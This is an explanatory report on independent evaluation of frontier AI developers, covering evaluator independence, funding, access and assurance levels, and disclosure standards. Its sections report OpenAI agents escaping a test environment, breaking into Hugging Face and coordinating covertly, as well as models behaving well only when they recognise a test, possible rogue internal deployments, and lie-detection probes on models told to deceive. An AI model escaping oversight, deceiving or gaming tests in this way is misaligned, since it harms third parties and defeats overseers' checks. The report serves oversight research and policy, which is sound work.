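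Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks in other ways. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer it belongs to, and they refer to it by a codename. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are rivals, but all four trusted METR enough to take part in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

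Facts that are both trade secrets and evidence about risk are harder to deal with. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, rivals would want to know how much a company's models speed up its own research, and so would anyone trying to judge whether AI development is getting out of control.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, findings and what to publish, while it checks and approves reports from new evaluators until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It told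 Reuters that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators may disclose any large cuts.

The documents are only partly consistent with these replies. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. A week after the Reuters story, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR had worked with Anthropic on several reviews over the previous year, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto this one or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had agreed to the review before the new arrangement and expected different terms in future.

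Anthropic announced that arrangement on October 15. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees would work at the company with access comparable to that of its own staff, and could publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

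METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

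Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, over which it held a veto, but cut a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had no veto. This is probably because the October review drew only on a document that Anthropic had written, while the November assessment drew on extensive internal data. A developer has little to redact when an evaluator has seen few secrets, so a report without redactions may simply come from an evaluator who saw very little.

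METR used its freedom to disagree in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that controlled the review's conclusions would have had a reason to remove the second one.

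Readers cannot check METR's reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a serious problem for the whole idea of auditing AI companies. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent at best. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

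Current arrangements do not solve this problem. Editorial independence protects the evaluator's right to state a conclusion, but readers cannot see the redacted evidence and have to take the conclusion on trust. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Accenture, METR and CAISSI

On the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

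Accenture fails the letter's test on business ties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could embarrass it in front of its clients. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better, but says that neither source exists yet. If Anthropic treats Accenture like other new evaluators, it will also sign off on Accenture's reports at first.

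Choosing Accenture has some advantages. It is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, which a small assessor might not be, and as a heavy user of Anthropic's product it has its own reasons to want the flaws found. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. But Andersen was a large firm too, and its other business with Enron undermined its independence.

METR is funded by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. It does receive in-kind support that a developer could withdraw, because it uses significant amounts of free model access from the companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

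METR's critics are more concerned about personal ties to AI companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a fair defence of the investigation, but the tie would matter in any later one.

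Some critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity. A prior belief that AI is dangerous might make an evaluator too alarmed, which is the opposite of the leniency that might come from having friends at a company. The two biases would not necessarily cancel out.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge frontier models. A rule against all such ties would indeed exclude many of the people who know what to look for. Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models would avoid friendly evaluators, but a rival has strong incentives to exaggerate flaws and to pick up trade secrets during the review. For METR, disclosing ties and keeping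 staff off projects where they have a conflict of interest seem more workable than a ban.

The American government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), raises a problem that the open letter doesn't cover. CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. According to the story, which PBS News ran as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence.

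A government centre can easily meet the letter's conditions on ownership and commercial ties, because those conditions concern interference by the companies. But the White House has its own interests in the results. It may want American companies to stay ahead, or may be in a dispute with one of them. Curi reports that it favours industry self-regulation, which would be harder to defend if the centre found serious dangers. An informal reporting line is also hard for outsiders to monitor, because it need not appear in any law or published chart. This does not prove that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding, but the public needs a government evaluator to be independent of the White House as well as of developers.

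### What employees may tell an evaluator

An embedded evaluator learns a great deal by talking to employees, so its independence also depends on how the developer treats those who speak to it. Suppose a developer fires a researcher after the researcher talks to an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher leaked confidential information, and the researcher says the company is punishing them for speaking candidly.

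Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. An outsider cannot settle the question from the two sides' statements alone, and would need to know what the researcher shared, what the policy said and whether the company enforced it the same way in other cases.

Whoever was right, other employees who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably tell them less. The open letter includes a request for candid conversations with staff, but its protection from retaliation covers only the evaluators. Both sides would benefit from a clear written rule on what employees may tell evaluators and a way to report disputes to someone other than the employer. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate, and employees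 could use such a channel too.

### Who should pay

Each way of paying for evaluations gives the evaluator a different party to please.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Keep the client |
| Developers jointly, through a levy | An independent fund | Keep the fund's approval |
| An association that also insures its members | The association | Avoid accidents that it would have to pay for |
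| Government | A public agency | Keep the support of officials |
| Donors | The evaluator seeks its own work | Study what donors care about |

Payment by the developer is the easiest funding to arrange and can raise the most money. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture comes to at least $200 million a year. By contrast, METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. If developers' money remains so much more plentiful than donations, most new evaluators will probably work for the companies they evaluate.

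Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors so that none becomes too close to one company.

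The levy removes the direct tie between an assessor and the company it assesses, but the industry still has influence over the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions stay voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can stop paying. Rotation also has a drawback, because an embedded evaluator needs time to learn how a company works.

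The German inspection associations known as TÜV began with a different incentive. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because it insured the boilers, the association would lose money if it passed a bad one. This gave it a reason to inspect carefully despite the potential conflict of interest in being founded by the businesses it inspected.

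That incentive is difficult to reproduce for AI. Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that pass credible assessments, but they would need to know roughly how likely an accident is and how much it would cost. Boilers exploded one at a time, whereas an AI failure could harm people in many countries at once, and Koivula and Tlaie accept that such systemic risks make insurance much harder. They also want laws that make developers liable for the harm. Without liability, the victims bear the loss, and the insurer has little reason to care about the quality of the assessment.

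Public money frees evaluators from commercial pressure but exposes them to political pressure, as the CAISSI case suggests. Mixed funding can reduce their dependence on any one government. METR, for example, receives money from AISI and private donors and has a contract with the European AI Office.

Donations have kept METR independent of developers' money, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors also fund the tests that interest them, so those who fear a catastrophe will pay for tests of catastrophic risk, but fewer may pay for tests of discrimination or privacy. CDT warns that outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, and relying on donors could have that effect.

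A levy run by an independent fund looks like the best of these options for routine evaluations, with public agencies doing work that needs classified information. But no funding model by itself gives an evaluator access. Without a legal duty to cooperate, Anthropic could decline an assessor assigned by the fund, as it did with AISI.

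## What evaluators need to see

Access limits what an evaluator can conclude, even one that is well funded and has full editorial freedom. A developer can give evaluators access to the model itself, information about the model, and the company's staff and records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access to the model by depth into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

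### Access to the model

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. The developer can give evaluators much more than the public gets by adding earlier snapshots, the model's unedited written reasoning, a helpful-only version, and a switch for the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. These additions let an evaluator distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that refuses to use it. But nobody can try every prompt, so the result still depends on the evaluator's skill at writing them. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger).

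Grey-box access shows evaluators some of what happens inside a model. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Users normally see only the token it picks, but grey-box access can let evaluators see the probabilities too. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who collects 500 answers has a 61% chance of never seeing it, whereas one who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is. With grey-box access, evaluators may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. This can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed, so it gives a better idea of the worst someone could do with the model.

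White-box access also gives evaluators the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and its gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the result. With these, they can search systematically for attacks or train a "probe", a small model that reads the activations and predicts, for instance, whether the large model is lying. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model.

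Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators now need access to a model's internal activations because models can tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its answers are poor evidence of how it will behave in real use, but its activations might still show that it recognised the test.

### Information, staff and time

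Evaluators use information about a model to choose tests and interpret the results. A list of the hazardous topics in the training data suggests which abilities to test for, and the settings of the released product show which tools the model will have. Full transcripts of the developer's own tests let evaluators judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly run test. Developers often provide much less. Charnock and colleagues note that for one evaluation, METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

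Evaluators need access to staff and records to find out what they cannot learn by testing a model, such as whether the company followed its own release procedure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare written policy with release checklists, incident reports and records of decisions, and to interview staff from several teams about what happens in practice. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that embedded evaluators start with three areas that depend on this kind of evidence: how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well its models are aligned.

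Evaluators also need enough time to use all this. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given one to three weeks can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities with tools they already have. They rarely have time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a run that failed. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half of the Code's 20, and AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, a fifth. With a longer period, however, the developer may change the model while evaluators are still testing it.

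Evaluators also need enough computing power to repeat tests and to let an agent work on a hard task for long enough. More of one resource can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who sees probabilities needs fewer samples, which saves time. But a thousand pages of documents are of little use to someone with a week to read them. Charnock and colleagues also think some backdoors would stay very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who had the whole training dataset.

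### Access levels for the EU Code

The EU Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Under the Code, appropriate access may be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each of these three standards.

Access Level 1 (AL1), Charnock and colleagues' reading of best practice, is an extensive form of black-box access. The evaluator gets the snapshots, the helpful-only version, the written reasoning, control of the filters, and 20 business days for the evaluation. It also learns which hazardous topics the training data covered, what instructions the developer gives the model in use, and how well the safeguards perform. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

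For a large jump in ability, they suggest AL2, which adds token probabilities, fine-tuning, the filters' responses to each request and details of the developer's test methods. They consider AL2 in line with the state of the art because companies had already given outsiders several parts of it. They also think developers can clearly provide it, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards can probably handle any that remain. AL3 adds activations, gradients, direct access to the filters, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports, with more than 20 business days to study them. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

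Basing the lower levels on existing practice makes them realistic, but it also lets developers set the standard. If every company gives evaluators little, that counts as best practice. The 20-day minimum avoids this problem because the Code specifies the number of days.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An access level describes what the evaluator received. A reader deciding how far to believe the evaluator's conclusion also needs to know what the evaluator accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues grade this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates are what they expected in January 2026.

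| Level | Typical access | Length and cost | What it could miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, some scores behind the outputs, a few interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skilled elicitation | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across teams | Months; $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
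| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, any process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

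Audits at higher levels can be relied on even when the company is less honest. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor re-runs a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. These checks would expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 looks like AAL-1 because it relied mostly on Anthropic's own numbers.

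The top two levels are out of reach because the auditor would have to rule out things such as a secret training run or an undeclared copy of a model without safeguards. It would need to account for the company's computing power closely enough to know that none had gone to a hidden project, which Brundage and colleagues call technically challenging. The auditor would also need records that the company couldn't forge and, for AAL-4, checks on the chips, including taking some apart to look for tampering.

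The obstacles are also organisational. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors who stay for years and are not paid by the company. AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Their dates for both levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

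### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Both schemes assume that deeper access gives better results. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by simulating auditors with different resources and measuring how well they did.

Each simulated auditor was a probe that learned to make an audit judgement from the information it was given. Goyal and colleagues varied the probe's access to the model, its data and its computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They varied the data by changing the number of queries or transcripts, and the computing power by changing the probe's size, measured in parameters,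 the numbers it adjusts as it learns. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and probe size |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
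| Detect lies | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access, up to the first hidden layer |

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe cut the error in the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them can estimate it without more access.

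In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a query but reports the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute input so that it reversed the model's answer while keeping its apparent confidence about the same. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the answer stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the amount of data or computing power. On average, adding access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer then added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Additional queries stopped helping after about 100 per model.

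The lie detection tests used models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, told it either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90. One hidden layer raised this to 0.98, and even with only 100 transcripts the probes scored 0.92. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

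Full access helped more on Mistral than on Gemma. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A rule on access that suits one model could therefore be wrong for another.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained probes on new kinds of lies. In one, a model denied knowing something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the lies told under pressure, the probes did no better than guessing for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Here, once the probes had access to hidden layers, extra access modestly lowered the score, and in most cases extra data lowered it too. Goyal and colleagues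 suspect that the probes had learned peculiarities of the lies they were trained on, perhaps traces of the instruction to deceive.

These results refute the claim that more access always gives a better audit, but they don't show that less access is better, because an auditor can ignore a hidden layer it doesn't trust. For manipulation, no amount of data or computing power made up for seeing only the answer. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

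The results are weak evidence of how much access a real audit needs. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, and the third used lies from a benchmark. The charts that compare resources show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which a real auditor could not pick out without knowing the right answers. The experiment also left out fine-tuning, documents and interviews. Its most useful lesson may be that white-box access alone won't solve the problem of models that behave well only during tests if lie-detection probes trained on one kind of lie fail on another.

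### The OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, is the outside account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

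Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. They report that the investigators had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

By working on the premises, the investigators collected evidence about the agents' reasoning that no outsider could have. The ban on queries limited what they could learn, though. Records can show what the agents did, but an investigator has to run the model again to learn what they would have done in slightly different circumstances.

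The six-day investigation left out much of what METR thinks a full one should cover. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants a full investigation to establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have been willing to do something worse. It should also look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry can give the public the basic facts sooner. The short investigation was a reasonable first step but could not replace a full one.

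The incident also shows the limits of testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, but it has a stake in this because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

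### METR's 2026 risk assessments

METR's pilot exercise of February and March 2026 examined whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

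METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Testing the models can provide evidence about means and motive, but opportunity depends on a company's security and monitoring, which an evaluator can't see from outside. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

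METR acknowledges that any company in the pilot could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, at any point before approving the use of its information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It made these choices partly to protect its relationships with the companies. An evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill for access has to limit its criticism of them, even if it is unpaid.

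METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, and proposes three lines of future work. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. It would also assess whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. All three need evidence from inside the developer, and black-box access to a released model would provide very little of it.

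Developers have started to promise evaluators more access, but their arrangements vary. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

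### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators deeper access. Token probabilities improve an evaluator's estimates, but Charnock and colleagues note that they may also let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design. Details of the safety filters would help anyone trying to get past them, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Deeper access can also expose personal information, and supervising visitors takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release.

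Many of the remedies come from other industries. Companies considering a merger let a "clean team" see sensitive files but keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could likewise give evaluators monitored laptops, expiring accounts, and access to only the files they need, and log everything they open. Contracts can make evaluators liable for leaks. These measures are probably enough to protect trade secrets at AL2, but a contract can only punish a leak after it happens, so the most dangerous material calls for arrangements in which the evaluator never holds it.

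*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully if the evaluator lacks privacy from the developer. When an evaluator sends its questions through a developer's systems, the developer could record them and prepare the next model for the same test.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a technical answer to both problems (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model and the test questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the answers. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software for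 submitting and approving each side's code. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unreleased questions. AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, used questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons and took no payment, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

This went further than a 2024 trial by Anthropic and AISI, which used only a public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions. But the new trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model well behind Google's best. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators' privacy depends on cryptographic checks that Google cannot bypass. The trial was a black-box test that protected a set of questions and answers, so it did not show that an enclave can support weeks of work on a large model's activations. Its results also don't apply to interviews or internal documents,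 for which developers and evaluators will still have to rely on contracts and supervision.

### Turning access into evidence

After companies promised to give evaluators access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure the results would be useful. A developer can easily announce that six outside evaluators have desks in its building, but that doesn't show what they found or whether they could have found a problem.

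Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. If a developer claimed that its monitoring covers every internal agent, for instance, an evaluator would know which records to ask for and could disprove the claim by finding a single unmonitored agent.

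In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it. METR could reach this conclusion without showing that the risk was high, because Anthropic had made an argument that others could check.

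## What developers should publish about capabilities and limits

METR could read non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, but customers, journalists and most scientists have only what a developer publishes. Public capability transparency means publishing what a model can do, where it fails and how the developer found out.

Disclosure differs from openness, which means letting anyone download a model's weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which release the weights of their flagship models, scored 26, 32 and 31. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and keeps its flagship's weights private, scored 72. Outsiders can use released weights to run their own tests, but the weights don't show which tests the developer ran or which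 results worried it.

Transparency also differs from confidential reporting to a regulator or a body such as AISI. A regulator can review details that would be dangerous to publish, but confidential reports don't help a hospital choose between two models or let outside biologists spot flaws in a test. The law uses both approaches. The EU's AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, while California requires a public transparency report.

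### What a useful disclosure contains

A reader should be able to check whether the test results support the developer's conclusion. That takes more than a list of scores.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version tested | An earlier snapshot may be weaker than the released model |
| Abilities and known failures | Users need to know which tasks to keep away from the model |
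| The test's tasks, format and scoring | A model can guess at multiple-choice questions, and a short test gives a noisy score |
| Elicitation: prompts, tools, time and number of attempts | A low score may reflect a weak effort by the testers |
| Scores of humans or earlier models | A score of 60% means little by itself |
| Number of runs and margin of error | A small difference may be chance |
| Unfavourable results | A developer can make almost any model look safe by choosing which tests to report |
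| Safeguards active during the test | A refusal can hide an ability |
| Who else tested the model, and on what terms | A few days with a restricted model is weak evidence |
| How the results led to the decision | Readers need to know what would have changed it |

Elicitation can change a result greatly. Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The lower numbers were accurate, but a reader who didn't know how the testers got them would have badly underestimated the models.

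The case for publishing unfavourable results comes partly from other industries. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. AI developers publish some bad news, as OpenAI did about GPT-6 Astra, but readers can't tell how much more there was unless the developer also lists the tests it ran but did not report.

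### The STREAM standard

Medical researchers have long had a common checklist, CONSORT, for reporting clinical trials. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to serve a similar purpose for AI evaluations, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. Red-teaming and human uplift studies need further criteria.

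STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is meant to inform
- how the testers built and graded the test
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- the human or other baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results

Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. For a human baseline, for example, the minimum is to state the number of participants and their qualifications. A full point also requires explaining how the testers recruited them, because experts from a single laboratory may share the same blind spots. For the model's performance, McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most useful figures in most cases. The average shows typical behaviour, and the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could be enough to cause harm.

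Some of the criteria concern the developer's judgement more than the test. The developer should say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it recorded this with a credible outsider before testing. It should forecast how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people improve their prompts and tools. It should also report any notable disagreements, and how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that staff had only hours or days to do this before some past releases.

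All of this has to appear in a single document, because few readers of a system card will search a dozen academic papers to find out what a score means. If a benchmark's designers published a human baseline but the developer leaves it out of its own report, the developer gets no credit.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and receive full marks, and its model could still be dangerous. But readers would have enough information to see that the test was poor.

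### What readers can conclude about a novice

If a developer writes in a system card that "The model does not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon" and gives no further detail, readers learn what the developer believes and almost nothing else. The novice could be a teenager or a biology graduate. "Help" could be measured against a web search or against no help at all. "Significantly" could mean "by an amount that matters" or "by more than chance would explain".

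The developer could start by defining its terms. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample text for a fictional model, in which novices have at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and about $15,000. They are trying to make one of the pathogens or toxins that the US government controls most tightly. From this, a reader can tell which danger the developer considered, and that the claim does not cover a trained virologist or a government laboratory.

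Next the developer names its evidence, a multiple-choice test on fixing problems in laboratory experiments. This shows the reader that no novice took part. The claim is about what people can do with the model, but the test measures only its laboratory knowledge. A model that fails an easy test of this kind probably can't coach a beginner, but one that passes might still coach badly.

The developer then reports that the model scored 47.3% and that people with science degrees score 60%. The model's score would mean little without that comparison. Before the test, the developer had told an outside body that it would treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacked the ability, and a higher score as a reason for more testing. It ran the test ten times, and the 95% confidence interval is 42.1% to 52.5%, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, and the claim now looks well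 supported.

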